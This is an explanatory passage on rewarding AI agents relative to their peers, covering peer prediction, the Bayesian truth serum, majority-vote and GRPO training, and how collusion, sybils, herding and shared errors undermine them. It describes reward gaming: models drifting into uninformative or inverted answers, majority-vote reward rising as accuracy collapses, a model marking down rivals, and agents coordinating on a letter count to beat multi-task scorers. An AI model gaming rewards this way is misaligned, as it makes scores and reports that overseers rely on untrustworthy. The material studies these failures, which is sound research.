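# Collusion, sybils and herding when AI agents are rewarded relative to their peers

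## Rewards that depend on what other agents report

A relative reward is a payment or a training score that depends on an agent's output and on the outputs of its peers, with little or no use of the correct answer. The agent may be a language model (a program trained to produce text), a pollution sensor or a person filling in a survey. A peer is another agent, or another answer drawn from the same model. Economists and computer scientists first designed such rewards to pay people for product reviews, image labels and other reports that nobody was going to check. AI developers now use them to train and grade models. The schemes differ, but nearly all assume that peers arrive at their answers separately, and that assumption can fail in several different ways.

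### Why score agents against one another

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding unverifiable reports and advised against using any of them when verification is possible. Without an answer key, an agent's best report depends on what others report, and agents can collude to raise their rewards. An answer key removes that dependence. Lehmann also found only sparse and weak evidence that the schemes make people more truthful, mainly because respondents seldom understand how their reports determine their payment. This matters less for a model in training, because a score can change the model's behaviour even if the model doesn't understand the formula.

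Often, though, there is no answer key. A travel plan or an industry analysis has no single right version, which is why Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare answers with each other in *ArenaRL*. The right answer to a forecast for the next century will arrive too late to be used for rewards. Other problems have a definite answer that the available judges cannot recognise. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that reliable answers become harder to obtain as models reach or pass human expertise in specialised fields. Scalable oversight is the general problem of getting a dependable reward when supervision is scarce or, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) puts it, "less capable than the systems being supervised". A weak judge is worse than a noisy one, because training can push a strong model towards whatever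 errors the judge happens to reward. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, propose peer-based scoring for language models for this reason.

### Four kinds of relative reward

The simplest scheme rewards agreement. In the ESP game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish described in 2004, two strangers saw the same image and earned points when they typed the same label. The game produced many labelled images cheaply, but it also rewarded obvious labels over precise ones. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but doubts that the partner will does better to type "lynx".

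Peer prediction rewards an agent for how much information its report carries about a peer's report. Faltings, in *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, illustrates the need for it with a passenger whose flight on an airline with an excellent reputation arrived eight hours late, without the luggage. If passengers are rewarded for matching another passenger's rating, this one would do best to give a good rating. Peer prediction instead converts each rating into a forecast of the other passenger's rating and rewards the forecast's accuracy. A bad rating becomes a forecast in which bad ratings are somewhat more likely than usual, though perhaps still a minority. That forecast matches what the passenger expects after the bad flight, so the honest rating earns the most. Variants include the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents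 predicted, and methods that compare reports across several tasks.

Competitive schemes reward an agent for beating its peers. In the fullest version that Zhang and colleagues describe, a model produces N answers to one request, a judge model compares every pair, and each answer's score is its win rate, the number of peers it beats divided by N − 1. They prefer ranks to ordinary marks because, as a model improves, its answers grow alike and the judge's marks bunch together (between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1, say), so random error in the marking outweighs the real differences. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) applies the tournament idea to long-form writing. A drawback of ranks is that, if there are no ties, the win rates in a group always add up to N/2, so the group's total reward doesn't fall if all its answers get worse together.

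Finally, a majority vote can serve as a training signal. A model answers the same question many times, and the most common final answer is treated as correct. Samples that give that answer receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. This resembles rewarding agents for agreeing with each other, except that all the voters are samples from one model, which is then trained on the reward. He et al. found early gains followed by decline. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) documents a run in which the reward kept rising while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

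In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write 35 questions each, answer all 420, and mark one another's answers from 1 to 10. The ranking excluded models' marks for themselves. To check the marks, they ran the same procedure on two existing question sets with known answers. A model's average mark from its peers tracked its accuracy closely, with correlations of 0.904 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 0.873 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Self-marks tracked accuracy much less closely on TruthfulQA (0.538). On the questions the models had written, however, peer marks for individual answers had a correlation of only 0.520 with a human annotator's marks. The method therefore ranked whole models well but single answers only moderately well, and a training reward has to work on single answers. The twelve models were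 also only following instructions. Margalit and colleagues point out that a model trained to climb such a ranking could do so by marking down its rivals.

### Signals, reports and equilibria

Four terms from game theory help describe when a relative reward favours honesty. An agent's signal is what it privately believes about the answer before reporting, and its report is what it submits. In a truthful equilibrium, all agents report truthfully and none would gain by being the only one to misreport. In an uninformative equilibrium, agents report without regard to their signals, and again none would gain by changing its report alone. Faltings gives the example of image labellers who all type "horse" for every picture. Their labels always match, they avoid the effort of looking, and anyone who starts describing the pictures honestly loses money.

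In a standard example, two agents judge the same claim, which is equally likely to be true or false. Each agent's signal is right 80% of the time, independently of the other's. Each agent earns 1 if their reports match and 0 otherwise. If both report truthfully, they match when both are right or both are wrong, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If both always report "true" regardless of their signals, they match every time.

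| What the two agents do | Chance of a match | Share of matching reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both report their signals | 68% | 94% |
| One reports its signal, the other always says "true" | 50% | 80% |
| Both always say "true" | 100% | 50% |

Truthful reporting is an equilibrium here. If one agent switches to always reporting "true", its expected reward falls from 0.68 to 0.5. If two agents switch together, each one's expected reward rises to 1, but their reports become worthless. The equilibrium guarantee covers only one agent deviating alone, and the same limit applies to the more sophisticated schemes. In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note that the truthful equilibrium typically does not give the highest reward in ordinary peer prediction. They redesigned the rewards for questions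 with two possible answers so that it would.

The example also favours plain agreement, because true and false claims are equally common. Suppose instead that 90% of claims are true. An agent whose signal is "false" should still think the claim more likely true than not, and should expect its peer to report "true" about 62% of the time. Like the airline passenger, it does better to suppress its signal, so truthful reporting is no longer an equilibrium.

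Peer prediction avoids it by using a proper scoring rule, a formula for scoring probability forecasts under which stating one's real belief maximises the expected score. One example is the Brier rule. In the form that Kong and colleagues use, a forecaster who gives an event probability q scores 2q − q² − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 2(1 − q) − q² − (1 − q)² if it does not. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. Announcing 0.7 scores 0.82 if it rains and 0.02 if it stays dry, for an expected score of 0.58. Announcing 0.9 lowers the expected score to 0.50, and announcing 1 lowers it to 0.40. A rule that gave q for rain and 1 − q for no rain would not be proper, because the forecaster's expected score would be 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1, and the forecaster would do best by exaggerating. In peer prediction, the event being forecast is a peer's report instead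 of the weather.

Scoring reports against peers' reports instead of real outcomes weakens the guarantee that truthful reporting is best. Economists call a scheme incentive compatible if each participant does best by being truthful. In the strong sense of the term, truth is best whatever the others do. A proper scoring rule achieves this when real outcomes settle the forecasts, at least for agents that care only about their average score. In the weak sense, truth is best if the others are truthful too, which means that truthful reporting is an equilibrium. Schemes that score reports only against peers' reports are generally incentive compatible in the weak sense.

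### From a score to behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a rule scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Saying that the model "gains" by misreporting need only mean that misreports score higher and so become more frequent. This doesn't require the model to know about the reward or want it.

A common algorithm of this type, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with its peers when adjusting the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to reduce the resources needed for training. Earlier methods trained a second model to estimate the expected reward on each question, whereas GRPO samples a group of answers to the question and uses their average reward as the baseline. Each answer gets an advantage equal to its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard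 deviation. The update makes answers above the mean more likely and answers below it less likely, within limits on how far it may move the model. The training of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reasoning model, used 16 answers per question.

Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are correct, 10 share the same wrong answer and 2 are wrong in other ways. If the reward comes from an answer key, as the accuracy reward for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning problems did, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The answers are compared with each other but scored against the key, so training pushes towards the truth. If the reward comes from a majority vote, which *SpeCal* (2026) describes as representative of training without labels, the same algorithm gives the ten matching errors +0.77 each and the four correct answers −1.29 each. Once all 16 answers share the error, the algorithm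 can't correct it, because equal rewards make every advantage zero, as *RePO* (2025) notes.

When the peers are samples from one model, their strategies change together, whereas the equilibrium argument has one agent changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. An update that makes one sample more likely to always report "true" makes every sample in the next round more likely to do so, because they all come from the same parameters. The model can thus drift into the outcome in the third line of the table above without any agreement between separate agents.

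### How reports stop being independent

Four failures recur in the study of relative rewards, and they differ in what makes the agents' reports dependent on one another. In collusion, agents coordinate their reports, by agreement or tacitly, to raise their joint reward at the expense of accuracy. Their signals may be independent, but their reports no longer depend on those signals as honest reports would. A sybil is one of several identities that a single operator runs and that the scheme counts as separate agents, so one signal can be counted many times. In herding, agents set aside their own signals to follow the reports they see, so later reports add little or no information. Shared errors can occur without contact or strategy, when agents report honestly and separately but common training or data has caused the same errors in their signals.

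Suppose that ten agents in the standard example all report "true". If their signals are independent and their reports honest, the claim is almost certainly true, because all ten would be wrong about only once in ten million false claims. If they agreed to say "true" regardless of their signals, the claim has a 50% chance of being true. The chance is 80%, the same as with one honest report, if one operator with one signal runs all ten accounts, if nine agents copied the tenth, or if all ten learned the same mistakes from the same text. Reports on more claims would expose agents who always say "true", but would not separate the other cases. Ten sybils with one signal, nine copyists behind an honest leader, and ten agents whose errors coincide completely would all produce identical patterns of answers, right 80% of the time. So would a group that had agreed to repeat one member's signal. No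 statistical test on the reports alone can tell these cases apart, yet they need different remedies. Hiding answers until everyone has reported prevents copying but does not stop sybils. Requiring proof of separate ownership stops sybils but does not prevent shared errors.

Partial dependence is more common than complete dependence, and it is enough to distort a reward. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim as p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With the standard example's 20% error rates, this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. Independent agents therefore share an error on 4% of false claims. This doubles to 8% at ρ = 0.25, about the value Gorbett and colleagues measured in the text outputs of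 15 open-weight models. If errors on true claims behave the same way, the two agents match 76% of the time instead of 68%, so a reward for agreement pays them more even though neither is more accurate.

Adding more judges does not necessarily help. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.18 independent judges would, and that all nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Sampling one model repeatedly does not solve the problem either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, found that repeated answers from one model scattered almost independently around that model's average for a question, but the average itself was off, and every answer shared that error. Different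 models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. Similar training text could explain this, as could quirks of the questions or mistakes in the answer key, though an audit suggested that the key was not the main cause.

Correct and harmless outputs can coincide for similar reasons. Margalit and colleagues found that, of the 420 questions their twelve models wrote independently, 11 appeared word for word in the output of two to six models.

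## Peer prediction: paying a report for what it says about another report

Peer prediction began as a way to pay people for honest product ratings. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004, published in *Management Science* in 2005), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser had in mind sites such as eBay and Amazon, where customers do the work of writing reviews, other people benefit, and the site cannot independently check the reviews. They proposed scoring each report as a forecast of someone else's report.

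### From a report to a forecast

In Miller and colleagues' method, each rater reports a signal, such as "good" or "bad", to a centre that collects the reports and pays for them. The centre picks another rater as the peer and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each answer from the peer, assuming the first rater's report is honest. It then scores this forecast against the peer's actual report, using a proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic rule, a rater who reports a when the peer reports b receives ln g(b | a), where g(b | a) is the probability that the peer's signal is b when the rater's is a. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so in practice the centre adds a constant to every payment.

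In their example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. 85% of raters have a good experience with a high-quality product, and 45% do with a low-quality one. A rater who has a bad experience should still think there is a 54% chance that the next rater will report "good", so a reward for agreement would favour a false report of "good". Under peer prediction, the centre turns a report of "bad" into a 54% forecast that the next rater will report "good", and a report of "good" into a 71% forecast. The 54% forecast matches the rater's own belief, so the honest report earns −0.69 on average and the false one −0.75. The rater doesn't need to calculate any of this, but must trust the centre to do so correctly.

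In the standard example, an agent whose signal is "true" expects a truthful peer to say "true" 68% of the time, so the centre turns a report of "true" into a 68% forecast of "true" and a report of "false" into a 32% forecast. Under the Brier rule, an honest report earns 0.565 on average and a misreport 0.306. The method also works when 90% of claims are true, where rewarding plain agreement fails. A report of "false" then becomes a 62% forecast of "true", which matches the belief of an agent with that signal, and a report of "true" becomes a 78% forecast. An agent whose signal is "false" therefore earns 0.53 on average by reporting "false" and 0.47 by reporting "true".

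Multiplying every payment by the same number greater than 1 keeps honesty optimal and increases the reward for effort. In the standard example, an agent that guesses without reading the claim earns 0.435 on average, 0.13 less than one that reads it and reports honestly. If an agent needs to earn 0.2 more to justify the effort of reading, multiplying all payments by 1.55 is just enough.

### What the centre has to know

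To turn reports into forecasts, the centre needs the prior probability of each kind of product and the probability of each signal given each kind. The raters must also share these beliefs, or at least trust the centre's. Errors in these probabilities can remove the incentive to report honestly. Suppose that 90% of claims are true but the centre thinks only half are. It converts a report of "false" into a 32% forecast that another rater will report "true", and a report of "true" into a 68% forecast. An agent whose signal is "false" believes the probability is 62%, which is much nearer to 68% than to 32%, so it scores better by reporting "true".

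Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from past ratings, or asking raters for their prior beliefs before they see the product. They found it harder to deal with a rater who has another clue to the peer's report. For example, an economist on a mixed review panel may know how computer scientists will receive a proposal. If the centre asks only for the economist's own opinion, its forecast of the peer's report will omit that knowledge, and the economist may adjust that opinion to correct the forecast. They propose asking about every aspect that could help predict the peer's report. This is feasible for a restaurant's food, decor and service, but less so for tasks with many incidental features.

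### Constant reports are also an equilibrium

Even a centre with perfect knowledge can't stop agents from jointly ignoring their signals. If both agents in the standard example always say "true", the centre always forecasts a 68% chance that the peer will say "true", and the peer always does. Each agent then earns 0.795, compared with 0.565 for honesty, and an agent that switches to "false" earns only 0.075. The scoring rule still rewards a good forecast of the peer's report, but that report no longer depends on the claim.

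Changing the scoring rule cannot remove the problem in this setting. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings for two agents, one task and two possible answers. If a scheme collects only the answers and makes truthful reporting an equilibrium, it also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. Miller and colleagues did consider collusion, and showed how to make the payments add up to zero by having each rater fund another's reward, so that the raters as a group can't profit from constant reports. But constant reports remain an equilibrium, because an agent that deviates alone still lowers its own score. They also save the agents the effort of examining what they are rating.

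### Trick or treat: a test with people

Miller and colleagues expected raters to settle on honesty anyway, since raters can seldom communicate and many have ethical objections to lying. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* (2014) on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small jobs. They used payment rules from a later scheme by Jurca and Faltings that includes the original method as a special case.

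Players acted as children visiting one of two equally likely houses on Halloween. One house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70% of the time, and both gave gummy bears otherwise. Each child privately received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was, truthfully or not. The clown paid the children according to how their claims compared. Groups of three or four stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each player earned a dollar for taking part, plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. The 1,988 players, who had all passed a quiz on the rules, played 861 games. The analysis excluded 37 of these games because a player lost connection.

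| Payment rule | Expected pay if all are honest | Where the games ended |
|---|---|---|
| Three players; a match on M&M's pays $1.50, on gummy bears $1.20 | $0.91 | About 46% with everyone saying "M&M's", at most 5% honest |
| Three players; any match pays $1.50 | $0.98 | 36% with everyone saying "gummy bears", under 4% honest |
| Four players; unanimous claims are not an equilibrium | $0.90 | Under 5% with a fixed three-to-one split, none honest |
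| Four players; unanimous claims pay only $0.15 | $0.50 | Under 2% with everyone saying "M&M's", none honest |

Under the first rule, the share of games in which everyone said "M&M's" climbed from 8% to 46% as play went on. The second rule pays the same for either sweet, which Gao and colleagues hoped would make coordination harder. Players instead coordinated on gummy bears, which were slightly more common (55% of sweets), and some gave this as their reason in an exit survey. The four-player rules deterred unanimous claims, but only 16% to 20% of players told the truth throughout those games, and many others seemed to report more or less at random.

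In 411 of the games, one person played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two thirds of these players were honest throughout. Gao and colleagues concluded that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes no more effort than strategy. But the flat-fee players also had no peers to watch or coordinate with, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the payment rule. The other games used fixed groups with a visible history, which favour tacit coordination about as much as a game without talking can. Shnayder and colleagues mention another 2014 study, by Faltings, Pearl Pu and Bao Duy Tran, in which uninformative equilibria did not appear to be a problem. That study offered many possible answers, which makes it harder for people to settle on the same one. Still, *Trick or Treat* shows that ordinary people can find the uninformative equilibrium without communicating, and that removing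 it does not lead them to the truthful one.

### Comparing answers across tasks

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) distinguishes two ways to reduce the centre's need for prior knowledge. The centre can ask agents what they expect others to say, as in the Bayesian truth serum, or it can give each agent several similar tasks and learn from the reports which answers are common.

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh took the second route in 2013. In their scheme, as Shnayder and colleagues restate it, the centre secretly chooses a bonus task that both agents have done, and two other tasks, one from each agent. The payment is

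1[the reports match on the bonus task] − 1[one agent's report on its other task matches the peer's report on a different task],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The second term measures how often the agents would match merely because both favour certain answers.

In the standard example, truthful agents match 68% of the time on the same claim and 50% of the time across different claims, so each earns 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. Agents who always say "true" match every time in both cases and earn 1 − 1 = 0. If one agent is honest and the other always says "true", both match rates are 0.5 and the payment is again zero. Honest reporting also earns more when claims are unbalanced, and the scheme works without an estimate of the imbalance. When 90% of claims are true, an agent whose signal is "false" can expect a report of "false" to match the peer's report 38%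 of the time on the same claim and 26% of the time on another claim, a difference of +0.12. For a report of "true", the figures are 62% and 74%, a difference of −0.12.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that when each task has two possible answers, agents earn more if everyone reports honestly than under any other combination of strategies, except one in which everyone swaps the answers. The proof assumes that the tasks look alike in advance, that signals on different tasks are independent, and that one agent's signal makes the same signal more likely for the other. The agents must also be unable to tell which task is the bonus task, which the centre can ensure by shuffling the tasks.

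Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can fail when a question has three or more possible answers. Suppose two people mark essays from one to five. Someone who thinks an essay deserves a one may expect the other marker to give it a one or a two. If both agree to write "one" for all ones and twos, they match more often on the same essay, and this gain outweighs the penalty for extra matches across different essays. The rule is safe from such merging only if each signal makes every different signal less likely for the peer. Shnayder and colleagues checked this condition on 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible marks and for none with four or five.

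Their own rule, correlated agreement, removes the reason to merge. For each pair of signals i and j, define

Δᵢⱼ = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j),

the probability that the two agents receive i and j on the same task, minus the probability if their signals were unrelated. The centre counts two reports as agreeing whenever their Δ is positive, even if the reports differ, and then pays for agreement on the bonus task minus agreement across tasks as before. A one and a two on the same essay now count as a match, so the markers gain nothing by blurring them. In the standard example, Δ is +0.09 for matching signals and −0.09 for differing ones. Truthful agents earn the sum of the positive entries, 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Agents who ignore their signals earn zero because every row and column of Δ adds up to zero.

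Correlated agreement guarantees that no combination of strategies pays more than universal honesty, and that any combination in which someone ignores their signal pays less. It does not always penalise agents for failing to distinguish similar signals. If "ape" and "monkey" are positively correlated with the same peer signals, an agent can report either one for both without being paid less. The centre needs to know which entries of Δ are positive, and can estimate this from the reports by splitting the tasks in half and scoring each half with the signs found in the other. That takes many tasks, and the guarantee then holds only approximately.

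### Paying for information

Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck saw a common principle in such schemes, which is to pay each agent for the mutual information between its reports and a peer's. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. Claude Shannon's version is

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))],

summed over all pairs of reports. Truthful agents in the standard example share about 0.096 bits per claim. Agents who always say "true" share none.

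This works because of the data processing inequality. If an agent alters its signal before reporting it, by hiding it, blurring it or adding noise, the report can't carry more information about the peer's report than the signal did. So honest reporting does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the peer does. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) calls a scheme dominantly truthful if it has this property and also pays strictly more for truthful reports than for uninformative ones when the others are truthful. The second condition rules out a flat fee, under which honesty is also never worse. Dominant truthfulness is a much stronger guarantee than that of ordinary peer prediction, where honesty is best only if the peer is honest.

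The difficulty is to measure the information from a limited number of reports. Because Shannon's formula contains a logarithm, no fixed number of tasks yields an estimate whose average is exactly right for every possible pattern of signals, as *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, got round this with a different measure, the determinant of the table of joint reports. For truthful agents in the standard example, the table is:

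| | Peer says "true" | Peer says "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent says "true" | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Agent says "false" | 0.16 | 0.34 |

With two possible answers, the determinant is the product of the entries where the agents agree minus the product of the entries where they differ. Here it is 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09. If both agents always say "true", the table has one 1 and three 0s, and the determinant is 0. With two answers, the expected payment under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is twice the determinant, which is why it came to 0.18.

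Kong's proof relies on the fact that determinants multiply. An agent's strategy is a table giving the chance of each report for each signal, and the determinant for the reports equals the determinant for the signals times that of the strategy. A strategy's determinant never exceeds 1 in absolute value, and reaches 1 only if the strategy just relabels the answers. If an agent reports its signal 90% of the time and the opposite 10% of the time, its strategy has determinant 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8, so the determinant for the reports falls from 0.09 to 0.072. More accurate signals raise the determinant, which is 0.12 when one agent's signal is right 90% of the time and the other's is right 80% of the time.

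To pay the agents, the centre splits the tasks into two groups, counts each combination of reports in each group, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables of counts. On average the result is proportional to the square of the true determinant. With C possible answers, 2C tasks are enough, so two answers need four tasks. The centre needs no prior knowledge. It doesn't even need to know whether the agents tend to agree or disagree, because squaring removes the sign. Kong assumes that tasks look alike beforehand and that each agent uses the same strategy on every task.

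The guarantee concerns average payments, and individual payments are very noisy when there are few tasks. With four claims in the standard example, truthful agents receive +1 in about 5.6% of batches, −1 in about 2.4%, and nothing in the other 92%, for an average of 0.032. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) examines how quickly this noise shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

### Inverted answers

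If both agents swap "true" and "false" in every report, they match as often as honest agents do. They still earn 0.18 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, and the determinant is still 0.09. If only one agent swaps them, it earns 0.32 − 0.5 = −0.18 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Under Kong's rule it still earns as much as an honest agent, because the determinant becomes −0.09, which has the same square.

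Comparing reports with one another cannot fix this, because "true" and "false" are only labels, but one outside fact may be enough to detect inversion. If the centre knows that most claims are true, and honest agents would therefore say "true" 74% of the time, a pair that says it 26% of the time has probably inverted its answers. This doesn't help in the standard example, where the split is even. Shnayder and colleagues consider inversion unlikely in practice because it requires coordination and gains nothing. That is reasonable for people, who start out knowing what the labels mean, but less so for an agent that learns from scratch which reports are rewarded.

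### Agents that learn from their rewards

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, studied agents that adjust to their rewards instead of reasoning their way to an equilibrium. Two agents judge an endless series of tasks with two possible answers. In each round, an agent earns 1 if its report matches its peer's, and loses 1 if its report matches the peer's report from the previous round. Each agent can report its signal, invert it, always say 1, or always say 0.

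Economists often assume that learners have no regret, meaning that in the long run they earn on average at least as much as the best single option would have earned. Feng and colleagues' first result is that this assumption is too weak to rule out reports that ignore the agents' signals. For any payment rule that looks back over a fixed number of rounds, two agents can agree in advance on a sequence of such reports that leaves neither with regret.

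The positive result covers agents that track what each option would have earned so far, given the peer's actual reports, and favour the options with the highest totals. Familiar learning algorithms such as multiplicative weights work this way if their settings stay fixed. Feng and colleagues proved that two such agents will, with probability 1, eventually either both report truthfully in every round or both invert in every round.

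The constant options fail because their totals cannot keep growing. An agent that always says 1 gains a point when the peer says 1 and loses it in the next round, so its total stays between −1 and +1. The totals for truth and inversion always add up to zero, so when one falls the other rises. If one agent is truthful while the other inverts, each loses 0.18 a round in the standard example, and eventually one of them switches. Once both do the same thing, each gains 0.18 a round, and the growing total makes them more likely to continue. The algorithms treat all options alike at the start, so this argument gives no reason to expect truth rather than inversion.

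The conference version of the theorem was slightly too strong. Sergey Alexeev found the problem, and the revised version adds the condition that the chance of choosing a lagging option must shrink fast enough as the leader pulls ahead. Without this condition, the probability of choosing the common option still tends to 1, but occasional departures from it might never stop. The paper's simulations don't test the theorem, because an error in the code produced signals that violate the theorem's assumption of positive correlation.

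### A shared feature of the task

All these results assume that an agent has no information except its signal, but real tasks offer much more. Suppose two agents both say "true" when the text of a claim has an even number of letters and "false" otherwise, and that half the claims have an even number, regardless of whether they are true. The agents always match on the same claim and match half the time on different claims, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, nearly three times the reward for honesty. The table of their joint reports has 0.5 in each matching entry and 0 elsewhere, so its determinant is 0.25, which Kong proves is the highest possible value for two answers.

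| What both agents do | Plain agreement | Miller and colleagues, Brier rule | Same task minus different tasks | Determinant | Shannon information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report their signals | 0.68 | 0.565 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.096 bits |
| Invert their signals | 0.68 | 0.565 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.096 bits |
| Always say "true" | 1 | 0.795 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report the shared feature | 1 | 0.795 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 bit |

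The multi-task rules thus eliminate the reward for constant reports but leave a large one for equally worthless reports that vary together. Under Kong's rule, the reward is proportional to the square of the determinant, so agents get almost eight times as much for reporting the feature as for reporting the truth. Reporting the feature is also an equilibrium. If an agent switches back to honest reports while its peer counts letters, it gets no reward, because its signal is unrelated to the peer's report.

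The agents violate the assumption that each agent's report depends only on its own signal and on private chance. More precisely, once an agent's signal is known, its report must give no further information about the peer's report. Kong derives this from the condition that agents work without communicating, but agents that read the same text can coordinate through it, using a rule they agreed on beforehand or drifted into during training. The data processing inequality then no longer applies, because counting letters is not a way of processing the signal. The letter count is a second source of information, and the agents always agree on it. The other assumptions all hold: the claims still look alike in advance, and both agents use one strategy throughout. Shuffling the tasks does not protect Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule either, because each task keeps its letter count.

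Feng and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case because their four options don't include reporting a feature. If that option were included, its total would rise by 0.5 a round once both agents used it, compared with 0.18 a round for truthful reporting once both agents were truthful.

The feature can split the tasks unevenly. If a fraction f of them have it, reporting it pays 2f(1 − f) under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which is more than 0.18 for any f between 10% and 90%. The feature can also be less artificial than a letter count. Shnayder and colleagues give examples of students who grade essays by length and image labellers who go by the colour of the top-left pixel. Kong mentions participants who agree to answer with the first letter of the question. Kong also notes that Kong and Schoenebeck dealt with such low-effort signals by assuming that more sophisticated agents know what less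 sophisticated ones believe.

According to Shnayder and colleagues, correlated agreement is safe from such substitutes only if the intended signal produces a larger sum of positive Δ entries than any other feature the agents could use. This condition is demanding, since two agents whose signals are right 95% of the time would earn about 0.41 for reporting them but 0.5 for counting letters.

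## The Bayesian truth serum: paying for answers more common than predicted

Peer prediction in its original form works only if the centre knows in advance how likely each answer is. The Bayesian truth serum (BTS), which Dražen Prelec published in *Science* in 2004, removes this requirement by asking each respondent both to answer a question and to predict what share of the group will give each answer. An answer scores well if it proves more common than the group predicted, and a prediction scores well if it is close to the actual shares. BTS needs only one question, whereas the multi-task schemes need several similar ones.

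### Two reports and two scores

Let x̄ₖ be the share of respondents who give answer k, and ȳₖ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. A respondent who answers k, and predicts a share yⱼ for each possible answer j, earns

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

The first term, the information score, is positive when the answer is more common than predicted. The second, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The weight α sets how much the prediction score counts.

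Suppose that 40% of a group say "yes" and that everyone predicted 30%. With α = 1, the scores are:

| Answer | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (40% of the group) | ln(0.4/0.3) = +0.288 | −0.023 | +0.265 |
| "No" (60% of the group) | ln(0.6/0.7) = −0.154 | −0.023 | −0.177 |

When α = 1, the scores always add up to zero, whether or not anyone is honest. The average information score is Σ x̄ₖ ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ). Because ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the predictions, its logarithm is the average of their logarithms, so the average prediction score is the same sum with its sign reversed. For example, in a group of 100, the 40 who say "yes" gain a total of 10.6 and the other 60 lose the same amount.

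### Why honest answers tend to be surprising

An agent's own opinion is evidence about what others think. In the standard example, each agent expects 68% of its peers to share its signal, so the group's combined prediction for "true" lies between 32% and 68%. Each agent should therefore expect its own answer to be more common than the group predicts, whichever signal it has.

In a large, honest group judging a true claim, 80% say "true", and the geometric mean of the members' predictions for that share is 58%. Saying "true" earns an information score of 0.31, and saying "false" earns −0.62. If the claim is false, the two scores swap. An agent whose signal is "true" thinks the claim is 80% likely to be true, so it expects to score 0.13 by answering honestly and −0.43 by misreporting.

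The method also works when true and false claims are not equally common. When 90% of claims are true, an agent whose signal is "false" still expects most of its peers to say "true", but it expects an information score of 0.13 for answering "false" and −0.31 for answering "true". The agents, but not the centre, need to know the 90% figure, because the agents' predictions depend on it and Prelec's proof assumes that they all start from the same beliefs.

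When the information and prediction scores have equal weight, honest agents in the standard example earn zero on average, because they lose 0.13 through the prediction score and gain the same amount through the information score. A group that agrees to say "true" every time, and predicts that it will, also earns zero, so honest agents earn no more than colluding ones.

### How a bloc manufactures surprise

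Zero-sum scoring stops all the respondents from profiting together, but some can still profit at the expense of the rest. Suppose that 20 of 100 respondents agree to give an answer that the other 80 reject and expect only 1% of respondents to give. The 20 colluders know their own plan, so they predict 20%. The geometric mean of all the predictions is then 1.8%, and each colluder's information score is ln(0.2/0.018), or about 2.4. The colluders receive no prediction penalty because their predictions are perfect. Each of the other respondents loses 0.60, of which 0.43 is a penalty for failing to predict the colluders' answers.

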